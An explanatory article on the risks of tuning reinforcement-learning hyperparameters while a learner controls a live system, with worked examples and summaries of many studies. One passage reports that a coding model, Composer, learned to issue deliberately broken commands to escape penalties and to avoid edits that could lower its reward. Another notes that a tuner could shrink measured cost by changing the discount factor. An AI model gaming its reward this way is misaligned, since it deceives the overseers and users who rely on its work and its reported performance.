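# Tuning a reinforcement learner's hyperparameters while it acts on a real system: the risks and the safe methods

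## What is tuned, and what it means to tune safely

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. It acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to get high scores more often. Its hyperparameters are settings that control how fast it changes, how far ahead it looks and how often it tries something new. Ordinary training does not learn these settings, so a person or a second program has to choose them. Researchers usually do this in simulation, where a bad value wastes only computing time. Choosing them is harder when the learner already controls a factory process, a robot or a website, because the direct way to test a value is to let the learner act with it, and a bad value can harm the real system.

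### The learning loop

At each time step the learner receives a state $s$, which describes the system's current situation, and takes an action $a$. The system then moves to a new state $s'$ and gives a reward $r$. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule the learner uses to pick an action in each state. The goal of training is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

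Most algorithms also maintain a value estimate, a running prediction of the return. Hakhverdyan (2024), in *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of Q-learning, a popular algorithm that stores a prediction $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

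The term in brackets is the difference between the old prediction and a newer one that includes the reward just received. Suppose the old prediction is 2.0, the reward is 1.0, the best prediction for the next state is 3.0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The newer prediction is then $1.0 + 0.9 \times 3.0 = 3.7$, and the difference is 1.7. A learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 raises the estimate to 2.17, while $\alpha = 1$ raises it to 3.7, and a policy that takes the highest-valued action may then choose a different action because of a single observation.

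Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. One of the most common, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the value estimate predicted and less likely if they turned out worse.

A controller might have one action, such as a valve opening or a motor's torque, that must stay below 1.0. In a given state, its policy is a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. The learner samples each action from this distribution, so about two-thirds of the actions fall between 0.5 and 0.7. The mean reflects what has worked so far, and the spread provides exploration, without which the learner would never find out whether 0.65 works better.

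### The settings

The learning rate sets the size of each correction. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Driving Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on simulated driving, describes the usual trade-off, in which a high rate can converge faster but may overshoot or become unstable, while a low rate needs more iterations. On a live system, those extra iterations also leave a half-trained controller in charge for longer.

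The discount factor sets how much weight the learner gives to later rewards. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight at $\gamma = 0.99$, 74% at 0.997, and practically nothing at 0.9. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), which trained a game-playing learner, used 0.997 instead of the usual 0.99, on the grounds that a lower factor changes which policy is optimal at high levels of play. *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control* (2026) varied the factor in PPO and got the highest average reward at 0.9, along with signs of instability during training. On a live system, such instability would affect the machine itself, so average reward alone is not enough to choose the discount factor.

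Several hyperparameters control how much the learner explores. In $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, the learner takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and its best-known action otherwise. Policy-based methods such as PPO often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the learner for keeping its policy spread out. The entropy weight sets the size of this bonus. In the example controller, a larger weight helps keep the standard deviation from shrinking.

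Batch size is the number of recorded steps that the learner averages over in each update. Larger batches reduce noise, which makes the direction of each update more accurate.

The target-network refresh rate applies to methods that learn $Q$ with a neural network. The newer prediction in the bracket above comes from the same network that the update is changing, so the target moves with every correction. To steady it, designers compute the target from a second, older copy of the network and refresh that copy at intervals. *Beyond The Rainbow* found that refreshing every 500 updates worked best, but described the interval as closely tied to batch size and to how often the learner reuses stored experience. A search that tunes only the interval may therefore find a value that stops working once the batch size changes. *Storehouse* (2022), a warehouse-management test environment, uses a gradual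 version in which a coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how much of the new network is blended into the old, with 1 meaning full replacement.

PPO's clipping range, $\epsilon$, limits how much one update can increase the objective by changing the policy. The algorithm divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and clips this ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ in its objective. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value does not increase the objective further.

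Researchers search wide ranges of these settings. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) swept learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.0000005, a factor of 20,000, and values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 1.0. At $\varepsilon = 1.0$ every action is random. That setting is fine to test in a simulator, but nobody would run a real furnace on random actions to complete a sweep.

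### Hidden tuning and online tuning

Most published results depend on a hyperparameter search that the reader never sees, which Hakhverdyan calls hidden tuning. Researchers run the learner many times with different settings, keep the best settings, and report their performance without counting the runs used to find them. This is a fair way to test how well an algorithm can do when researchers can run as many copies of the system as they need, but it reveals little about how much interaction a learner needs on a system that exists only once. It also gives designers no reason to limit the number of hyperparameters, since each new one can improve the reported score while the extra tuning it requires goes unreported.

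Hakhverdyan's example is a learner that sets the priority of users' jobs on a shared computing cluster. To compare learning rates, the operators restart the learner with each value and run it long enough to judge that value. They cannot recognise a poor value until the learner has ranked real jobs badly for a while, which could disrupt many people's work for days. If they try five values for two days each, users spend eight of the ten days under values that the operators then discard. A report that hides the tuning would show only how the winning rate performed.

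In online tuning, those ten days count toward the evaluation, which starts at the first step. The learner has one run on the live system, and the hyperparameter search happens during that run.

Default values from public software are a reasonable choice, and Hakhverdyan's online tuner performed comparably to them but no better. However, defaults are in effect the product of hidden tuning, most likely on popular benchmarks, and a new system may look nothing like a benchmark. For example, a learner may need a high learning rate and little exploration if rewards come immediately, but a low learning rate and a lot of exploration if it must first search for them.

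### Learning on live systems today

Hakhverdyan lists process control, robot learning and recommendation as fields that fit the single-run setting, and counts hyperparameters among the main obstacles to deployment there. In process control, the learner adjusts industrial equipment, and there is seldom a duplicate to practise on. A recommendation service learns from how people respond to its suggestions, so every exploratory suggestion reaches a real user. The evidence for road vehicles is thinner. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, was introduced with the example of a self-driving car. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) names such cars among the applications that need safe learning, but neither source documents a car that updates its policy in traffic.

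*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a clearer case, in which Cursor, the developer of an AI code editor, updated its coding language model, Composer, from live use. Each cycle collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions, turned the users' responses into rewards, and adjusted the model's weights. The company then tested the new version and released it if it showed no significant regression. A cycle took about five hours. The team also said that the reward signal was noisy enough to require large batches, an example of the batch-size trade-off in a commercial product.

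Problems still arose despite the tests before release. Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training pipeline discarded those examples and so never penalised them. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since code it had not written could not lower its reward. The developers say monitoring caught this second problem, and they changed the reward in response.

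*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that an earlier Cursor product, which suggests a programmer's next edit, learned in the same way on a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Neither account explains how the company chose its learning rates or batch sizes, so both are evidence of live learning but not of online tuning. Cursor is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

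### Safety as a constraint

A designer could express safety through the reward alone, by subtracting a fine for each accident. OpenAI explained the weakness of this with a car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision: if trips pay well enough, reckless driving maximises the total. The alternative is to measure unsafe behaviour with a separate signal, the cost, and to decide in advance how much of it is acceptable. The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process:

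$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $d$ is the cost budget, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the runs that policy $\pi$ would produce. *Safety Modulation* (2025) sets the cost to 1 whenever a violation occurs. This suits the example controller, where $c_t = 1$ if the action exceeds 1.0. An algorithm can adjust the fine, known as a Lagrange multiplier, until the policy meets the budget.

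*SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to budgets above zero, such as the 25 used in a common benchmark, on the grounds that they mix up the statement of the problem with a hyperparameter of the algorithm. This objection is stronger when 25 is only the benchmark's convention than when an operator can say how many minor faults a month are tolerable. In both cases, the tuner must not be able to change the budget $d$, because it could then raise the reward just by loosening the requirement.

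A tuner can also lower the measured cost without changing the controller's behavior, by lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ in both the reward and cost sums. If a policy breaks the limit with probability $p$ at every step, its discounted cost is $p/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100p$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only $10p$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. The designer can prevent this by fixing the discount factor in the constraint and tuning only the one in the reward.

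### Three meanings of "safe"

Under a strict standard of safety, no violation ever occurs, or there is a high probability that none occurs. A looser standard is the budget above, which limits expected cost. Engineers who already have a controller they trust may instead require that the learner never perform worse than that controller.

The example controller shows how much these differ. The limit of 1.0 lies four standard deviations above the mean of 0.6, so a single action exceeds it with probability 0.000032, or about once in 31,600 actions. Over 1,000 actions the expected number of violations is 0.03, which is within a budget of, say, 0.1. The controller also meets a requirement that each action be safe with probability 99.99%, which is the kind of per-step probabilistic constraint that Brunke and colleagues define. But if the policy stays fixed and acts once a second, it has a 96% chance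 of at least one violation within 100,000 actions, or a little over a day. No Gaussian policy can satisfy an absolute ban on violations, because it always gives some probability to actions above the limit. With a limit this simple, an engineer would just cap the action at 1.0. Often, however, the limit applies to something the action causes later, such as a temperature, and no such cap is available.

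When cost counts violations, a limit on expected cost also limits the probability of a violation, but not the other way round. If the expected number of violations in a run is at most 0.01, the probability of any violation is at most 1%. But a system that stays within its limit in 99 runs out of 100 and breaks it 1,000 times in the other run also has a 1% probability of violation, and it averages ten violations per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a suitable cost function can imply a probabilistic constraint, although the two formulations are not equivalent.

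The baseline standard is based on reward, so it protects against a hazard only to the extent that the reward reflects it. Suppose the trusted controller always outputs 0.5, and the learner earns more reward with outputs around 0.6. The learner meets the standard even if it violates a safety constraint on rare occasions.

### What a method can promise while it learns

Brunke and colleagues want safety to hold during learning as well as for the finished policy, and they stress that any guarantee can come only from the assumptions built into the problem. Ruling out all violations requires strong assumptions. Robust control, one of the approaches they review, can keep a system within its limits from the start, but only if engineers know in advance a bound on everything the model leaves out. Without that bound, zero violations becomes a goal for the finished policy. *SB-TRPO* pursues this goal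 for deployment and assumes that training happens in simulation or in a controlled setting where violations can be contained.

A limit on expected cost is easier to guarantee during learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that every policy $\pi_n$ the learner executes satisfy $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$, where $J_c$ is the policy's expected total cost on the true system and $d$ is the budget. By the paper's theorem, this holds for all learning episodes at once with probability at least $1-2\delta$, for a chosen small $\delta$. An individual run may still exceed the budget. Expected cost also can't be observed directly, so the experiments estimate it from separate evaluation runs after each episode. On a live system, those runs would act on the real equipment too.

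A method can also guarantee baseline performance during learning, with high probability, if there is enough data from the trusted controller to show that a new policy is no worse. Without enough data, the learner has to keep using the baseline.

Tuning makes each of these promises harder to keep because a single hyperparameter setting can produce many policies. Even with a fixed learning rate, each update changes the policy, and the fiftieth policy may be harmful even if the first was harmless. A safety guarantee for online tuning therefore has to cover every policy that acts during a trial, including trials of settings the tuner later rejects.

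## How a hyperparameter setting leads to an unsafe action

A hyperparameter affects the machine indirectly, by changing how the learner updates its policy. The updated policy produces different actions, and those actions change the state of the system. Harm can therefore appear thousands of steps after someone chose the setting that caused it. The example controller, whose output has a mean of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a limit of 1.0, is simple enough to illustrate each stage of this process.

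### From the learning rate to the action

Suppose the controller samples an output of 0.75, and the result beats its value estimate by an amount $A = 1$. A basic policy-gradient update, the kind of rule on which PPO builds, moves the mean $\mu$ toward the action that worked:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \alpha\, A\, \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

The fraction is $0.15 / 0.01 = 15$, so the mean moves by $15\alpha$. A learning rate of 0.001 moves it to 0.615, and the risk hardly changes. A learning rate of 0.0167 moves it to 0.85, well past the action of 0.75 that worked, in a region the controller had sampled less than 1% of the time. About 6.7% of its actions now exceed the limit because the large learning rate moved the mean so far after one lucky observation.

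PPO's clipping does not reliably prevent this, because the probability ratio is 1 when an update begins, so clipping does not reduce the first step. In the example, that step raises the ratio for the action 0.75 to about 1.87, past the clipping limit of 1.2. If a neural network computes the mean, the step also shifts the output in other states, including ones the controller has not visited recently.

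Batch size and the target network affect the same step. Averaging over 64 independent observations cuts the random part of the step to an eighth of its size with one observation, so a learning rate that is safe with large batches may be dangerous with small ones. A target network that refreshes too often can feed an overestimate back into its own target, which keeps $A$ too high for the action that caused the overestimate.

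*TRIDENT* (2026), a paper on safe learning with several learners, bounds how far one update can push a policy over its cost budget. If the policy starts within budget, the update can raise expected cost by at most an amount proportional to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the size of policy change the algorithm permits and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Doubling $\delta$ therefore doubles the possible overrun. *ProSh* (2025) cautions that bounds of this type are accurate only when the permitted change is small, so they are least informative about the settings of most concern, those that permit large changes.

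### From the exploration setting to the action

The entropy weight works on the standard deviation. Suppose reward falls off with the square of the distance from the best action, at a rate $k$. A spread of $\sigma$ then costs the controller $k\sigma^2$ in average reward, while an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$ pays it $\beta \ln \sigma$ (plus a constant). The two balance at

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{2k}$$

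so quadrupling the entropy weight doubles the standard deviation. In the example, that raises the violation rate about 700 times, from 0.03 to 23 per 1,000 actions.

| Policy | Chance of exceeding 1.0 | Expected violations per 1,000 actions | Average wait for a violation, at one action a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.03 | 8.8 hours |
| Mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.2 | 2.3% | 23 | 44 seconds |
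| Mean 0.85, standard deviation 0.1 | 6.7% | 67 | 15 seconds |
| Mean 0.85, standard deviation 0.2 | 22.7% | 227 | 4 seconds |

The last row is much worse than the sum of the two above it. A learning rate and an entropy weight that are each tolerable when tested separately can still produce an unexpectedly bad result when combined.

If reward is nearly flat around the best action, $k$ is close to zero and almost nothing limits the spread. Language models have a similar problem. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an entropy weight of 0.001 had almost no effect, while 0.005 made the policy's randomness explode and ruined performance, so any usable weight lay within that fivefold range. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) found that the entropy bonus also conflicts with tight safety limits. Under a strict cost threshold, simulated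 rovers trained with the bonus performed worst because they kept exceeding the threshold and the penalty on cost grew without bound.

The timing of the noise matters as well as its size. Exploration that draws unrelated noise at every step can make a motor reverse direction many times a second, even if each command is within limits. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) warns that on real robots this can produce unsafe high-frequency torques and destructive vibrations. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) compared 50 schedules that set how closely each step's noise resembles the last, and plotted learning against jerk, the abruptness of a movement. Some schedules allowed efficient learning with smoother commands, but the study ran only in simulation and calculated jerk from the commands rather than from a moving arm.

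Limiting an exploration setting may not limit the resulting action. In *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a real robot arm learned to place beads. The learner chose 32 noise values, each between −5 and 5, and a pretrained model turned them into movements. The arm hit the table during the 32-trajectory run even though the values stayed within their limits. The researchers concluded that limiting the noise did not make the resulting movements reliable. This is one incident on one robot, but published evidence rarely comes from online learning on hardware.

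### How a short discount hides danger

The discount weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Suppose a higher output earns the controller an extra 0.2 in reward now but overheats a vessel 50 steps later, for a penalty of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted penalty is $10 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 6$, so the controller learns to avoid the higher output. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted penalty is only about 0.05, so the higher output gives a better return even though it overheats the vessel. A cost budget with the same discount would count the overheated vessel as only 0.005 of a violation.

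*λ-Reachability* (2026), which learns safety estimates for humanoid robots, interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines a discounted safety value that equals the probability of staying safe until an episode of this random length ends. At $\gamma = 0.9$, only about 0.5% of these imaginary episodes last 50 steps. The estimate leaves out the overheating because the imaginary episode has nearly always ended by then, while the real vessel keeps running.

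A longer horizon isn't always better, however. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) trained a separate risk estimator and switched to a recovery policy whenever the estimated risk was high. In their simulated navigation task, the best ratio of successes to violations came from a discount of 0.75 for risk and 0.95 for the task, which are horizons of 4 and 20 steps. They explain that collisions soon follow the actions that cause them. A longer risk horizon would probably also have marked harmless early actions as risky and triggered recovery too often. The right horizon depends on the delay between action and harm, which an engineer may be able to estimate better than a tuner can.

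*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested discount factors of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. With ten runs per value, the choice made no significant difference to violations. All three values give horizons of at least 50 steps, so the result provides little evidence about short horizons.

### Measured violations

Direct measurements of violations at different settings are scarce. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed ones, from simulated walking robots trained with a modified PPO. A separate recovery controller takes over when the robot leaves a safe region, and one hyperparameter sets how strongly the main policy imitates successful recoveries. The table gives the average over ten runs at each value of this hyperparameter, for the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged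 Ant.

| Imitation weight | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah falls | Ant reward | Ant falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2,781 | 200 | 1,874 | 2,412 |
| 0.001 | 4,770 | 33 | 2,936 | 423 |
| 0.01 | 5,886 | 142 | 3,038 | 531 |
| 0.1 | 5,258 | 112 | 2,136 | 168 |
| 1.0 | 5,352 | 236 | 1,010 | 7,738 |

A tuner that looked only at reward would choose 0.01 for HalfCheetah and accept about 4.3 times as many falls as at 0.001. The researchers chose 0.001 to avoid the extra falls. The runs varied a lot, with standard deviations often as large as the averages, so the small differences in the table mean little. The jump to 7,738 falls on Ant has a standard deviation of 18,532, which suggests that a few disastrous runs account for most of it. An operator who gets only one run could still get a disastrous one.

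The size of the safe region had an even larger effect. On Ant, a constant radius at a quarter of the maximum led to 4 falls and a nearly useless policy, while the full radius led to 25,700 falls. But shrinking the region can also increase falls. On the Go1, a simulated quadruped, the quarter-size region led to 2,010 falls and the half-size region to 390.

Daneshmand and colleagues also added random noise to every HalfCheetah action. Falls rose from 164 with no noise to 182, 388 and 1,659 at standard deviations of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The noise disturbed the recovery controller too, so this stress test resembles a faulty motor more than an exploration setting. Still, the response is uneven in the same way as the example controller's, where a safety margin covers small increases but not larger ones.

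Settings meant to make a learner cautious may not help early in training. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) varied the violation probability its algorithm would tolerate in a simulated task, with 500 runs. Whatever the tolerance, the actual probability took about 20,000 steps to fall from 0.3 to 0.1. The tolerance did control the safety of the finished policy, which was two to four times safer than required. Similarly, in algorithms that penalise constraint violations, a Lagrange multiplier that starts too small can allow violations to continue for a long time, as *CSPO* (2026) found for a common version of PPO.

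### Delayed blame

A tuner has to work out which setting caused an unsafe action. Suppose a trial with a high entropy weight widens the example controller's standard deviation to 0.2, and the tuner then switches to a low weight. The new weight changes the policy only through later updates. If the standard deviation takes 500 actions to shrink, those actions could include up to 11 violations, which the tuner will wrongly record under the low weight.

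The delay can also be longer than a trial. In one variant of their algorithm, Daneshmand and colleagues treated the recovery controller's actions as if the main policy had chosen them. Training broke down over the first 100,000 to 600,000 steps, so a tuner that judged this variant after 50,000 steps could easily have approved it.

Changes in the environment also make it harder to tell which settings are unsafe. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated car merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept switching. After a switch, the car keeps driving as it did in the old traffic until its policy catches up, and violations can come in bursts. A setting tested during a switch will therefore look more dangerous than one tested in calm traffic. A low learning rate may also contribute to the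 violations because it prolongs the outdated behaviour, so lowering the learning rate does not always make the system safer.

### Bad data

A learner trains on the results of its own actions, so a bad policy also worsens the data for the next update. The large step moved the example controller's mean action to 0.85, which cut the share of its actions below 0.65 from about 69% to 2.3%. The controller now collects very little data from the region where it used to work safely, so a wrong value estimate there may stay wrong for a long time. In a simulator, the researcher would restart, but on a live system the quickest way to get the missing data may be to restore an old copy of the policy, if the operators kept one.

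A recovery controller can also distort the training data, because when it takes over, the records contain both its actions and the learner's. In the failed variant described above, the updates handled this mixed data incorrectly, and falls on the Go1 rose 82-fold in one comparison and 164-fold in another. Another method trained normally with the same kind of data, so interventions don't have to disrupt learning if the update accounts for them.

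A collapsed policy can also look safe in the data. Some of the failed HalfCheetah policies barely moved, so they rarely fell. A tuner that minimised only falls could choose settings that make the robot stand still.

### Damage that stays

Restoring the old hyperparameter setting, or even the old policy, does not repair damage to the machine. Daneshmand and colleagues note that a fall can break a real robot in a way that no reset can undo.

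The damage may also make the old policy unsafe, in which case rolling back every software change would not restore the original level of safety. Suppose a violation wears the valve in the example so that it delivers 10% more than the controller commands. Any command above 0.909 then exceeds the limit, and the original policy causes about one violation per 1,000 actions, roughly 30 times as many as before.

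Averaging over trials can be misleading. A search that ends with an excellent setting may have a good average result, but a single early trial can destroy the equipment that later trials need.

### The best setting moves

Even a perfect search has a limited shelf life, because the effect of a setting depends on how far learning has progressed. Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, provided early evidence by mapping how return depends on hyperparameters at several points in training. They studied three pairs of algorithm and simulated task:

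- DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on CartPole
- PPO on BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking robot
- soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards randomness, on the one-legged Hopper

The study divided training into three phases of 50,000 steps for DQN and PPO, and four phases of 125,000 for SAC. In each phase, it tested 128 combinations of learning rate, discount factor and one other setting, with five random seeds per combination. After the first phase, every run started from the best policy of the previous phase. The study chose that policy by continuing the runs to the end of training, because early scores are a poor guide to final ones. This took 1,920 runs for DQN alone, and the results describe only a search that continues from the best policy after each phase.

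The hyperparameter settings that worked well changed considerably during training. PPO had a single region of good settings, which moved between phases. DQN's good region had become narrow by the last phase, with the best discount factor near 0.984. SAC worked well with a wider range of settings. Its good discount factors stayed above about 0.984 throughout, and more learning rates worked well toward the end.

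Results also depended heavily on the random seed. In the last phase, returns formed separate clusters across seeds for 80% of PPO's settings and 61% of SAC's. Five seeds are few for such a classification, but a single trial of one of these settings on a live system would show a return from only one cluster.

Mohan and colleagues measured return, not violations, so their study does not establish that the safest setting changes during learning. The running example gives good reason to expect that it does. Suppose higher outputs earn more, and learning gradually raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.8 while the exploration setting, the standard deviation, stays at 0.1. Violations rise from about 0.3 to about 23,000 per million actions.

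### A learning rate that defeated a fixed constraint

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) deliberately set a learning rate high enough to overpower a safeguard. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, on general questions and programming problems. The safeguard was the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, based on KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. They left the penalty at its default weight and raised the learning rate until PPO training began to collapse, meaning that the model started to drift into incoherent text. They then adjusted the penalty until training was stable again.

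A penalty can fail in this way in the running example. Suppose the penalty pulls the mean back toward 0.6 in proportion to its distance from 0.6. The pull is zero at 0.6, so the penalty doesn't shorten the first step, which takes the mean to 0.85. It takes effect only on the next update, after the controller has already used the new policy. A higher learning rate lengthens each step, so a penalty chosen for short steps may no longer be enough.

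Ma and colleagues also ran the training with no penalty. Reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as the distance from the original model increased sharply. An operator who watched only reward would have seen improvement until shortly before the failure.

The study supports the claim that the learning rate and constraint strength must be chosen together, but it does not give a safe range for either. The collapse happened as part of the researchers' tuning procedure, and they report the final learning rate of 0.000001 but no curve of collapse against learning rate. The model also served no users during training, and a broken copy could be deleted. Producing incoherent text is a different failure from exceeding a safety limit, and the penalty measured distance from an old model, which is at best an indirect measure of safety.

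### Are good defaults enough?

To avoid these problems, an operator could choose well-tested settings and leave them alone. This requires no trials, which is a major advantage when trials are dangerous. The best evidence for this approach comes from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), in which ten algorithms were trained on 114 datasets to derive strong default settings that transferred across datasets. However, the learners trained on fixed recordings, so their bad policies never affected the data they learned from. The importance of individual settings, including the learning rate, also varied substantially between datasets.

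Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to measure how much performance is lost by using one default setting in every environment instead of tuning for each. They take the average score when each environment gets its own best setting, and subtract the average score of the best single setting. If separate tuning scores 1.0 and 0.9 in two environments, and the best single setting scores 0.8 and 0.7, the sensitivity is $0.95 - 0.75 = 0.2$. Their experiments covered 4.3 million runs of PPO variants. On two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, one setting was near the top on the first and poor on the second, while a different setting was in the top quarter on both. A single setting can therefore work well on several systems, but success on one is weak evidence that it will work well on others.

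Other studies are less encouraging. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no learning rate that let DQN solve a majority of the benchmark's environments. DQN had looked insensitive to the learning rate on three classic control tasks, but no longer did when a fourth was added. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) found that the ranking of batch sizes could reverse completely from one video game to another. The best settings for short training also mostly failed to carry over to much longer training on the same games, which is a concern for any learner meant to run for years.

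Tuning in a simulator and then keeping those settings on the real system is a reasonable compromise if the simulator is accurate. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) moved policies between two physics simulators and found that, among the shared hyperparameters, learning rate and discount factor most affected how well the policies transferred. Transfer was very sensitive to hyperparameter values on HalfCheetah, but most values worked on an inverted pendulum. Real equipment can also change after the transfer. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tuned standard and safe algorithms on intact simulated robots, then removed and restored limbs during learning. Existing methods generally could not both stay safe and remember earlier skills. The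 study did not retune after the damage, so its results don't show how much the old settings contributed.

A good default is still the right starting point, and a tuner should justify every departure from it. But most defaults come from searches that ranked settings by return. Daneshmand and colleagues instead chose their imitation weight of 0.001, which they used on all three robots, to limit falls. Their search involved about 120,000 simulated falls, judging by the averages in their table.

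## Trying settings one after another, or on several learners at once

When the defaults work poorly, an operator has to try other settings. The simplest tuners run the learner with one setting, score the result, and use the scores so far to choose the next setting. Most of them optimize only reward, with no safety constraint, so their experiments show roughly how much interaction a search needs without one.

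### One setting at a time

A grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter, so five hyperparameters with two values each give $2^5 = 32$ settings. Bayesian optimisation usually needs fewer, because it fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting. The version Hakhverdyan used sorts past settings into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, estimates how the settings in each group are distributed, and proposes a new setting that resembles the first group more than the second.

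The number of trials a tuner needs depends heavily on how many hyperparameters it sets. On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, Bayesian optimisation found a good value for one hyperparameter within five trials. With several hyperparameters, it needed more than 20 trials of 100,000 steps each.

Hakhverdyan turned this method into a tuner for a learner that has only one run. The operator chooses the total number of steps $T$, the number of steps $M$ to spend on tuning, and the length $L$ of each trial. The algorithm then works as follows:

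1. Start a new learner with a random setting and run it for $L$ steps.
2. Give the setting and its average performance to the optimiser, which proposes another setting.
3. Delete the learner's weights and stored experience, reset the environment, and start again with the proposed setting.
4. After $M$ steps, train a new learner with the best setting found and let it run for the remaining $T - M$ steps.

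The main experiments used SAC and PPO on five tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D and Reacher. Each run lasted 3 million steps. Tuning stopped after 1 or 2 million steps, which allowed 5 or 10 settings to be tried for 200,000 steps each. The tuner set either the learning rate alone or several hyperparameters, five for SAC and seven for PPO. Hakhverdyan repeated each experiment 20 times.

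SAC sometimes did better with tuning than with its default settings. On HalfCheetah, tuning only the learning rate for 2 million steps beat the defaults, and tuning all five hyperparameters helped slightly more. But on Walker2D, tuning all five was notably worse than tuning one. PPO did about as well as SAC when only the learning rate was tuned, but much worse when seven hyperparameters were tuned. The chosen learning rate also differed widely between runs of the same experiment, so the result of a single search may depend heavily on luck.

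Resetting the learner for each trial would be a serious problem on a live system. With ten trials and a final deployment, an untrained policy would take control eleven times. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that violations were most likely early in training, and each reset would repeat that period.

The search range matters too. Hakhverdyan allowed learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1, and the top of that range is over 300 times SAC's usual 0.0003. PPO's clipping range could go up to 0.8. These ranges are reasonable in a simulator, but an engineer would probably have to narrow them a lot before running an optimiser on real equipment.

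### Tuning without resets

Hakhverdyan's second algorithm keeps the learner's weights and stored experience from one trial to the next. The simplest version changes the hyperparameter setting every 200,000 steps. With this version, SAC's performance on HalfCheetah collapsed at about 500,000 steps and never recovered, because a bad setting had left the network in a state from which it could not learn under later settings.

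The improved version saves a copy of the learner before each trial. If the trial's performance is $G$ and that of the last accepted trial is $G_{\text{last}}$, the algorithm keeps the new weights only if

$$G > 0.9\,G_{\text{last}}$$

and otherwise goes back to the saved copy. The 10% margin prevents a rollback every time performance dips by chance.

With this check, SAC improved steadily. Its total performance over 3 million steps was about the same as with resets on all five tasks, and it reached the level of the defaults but did not beat them. This is useful for a new system with no tested defaults, since the tuner needed no hidden runs. PPO did not benefit. Hakhverdyan suggests this may be because PPO's clipping keeps the weights too close to their starting values and because PPO has more hyperparameters to tune. In Flower-picker, a never-ending grid world in which the learner collects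 flowers and avoids thorns, SAC came close to its best known performance, while PPO did little better than random after 10 million steps.

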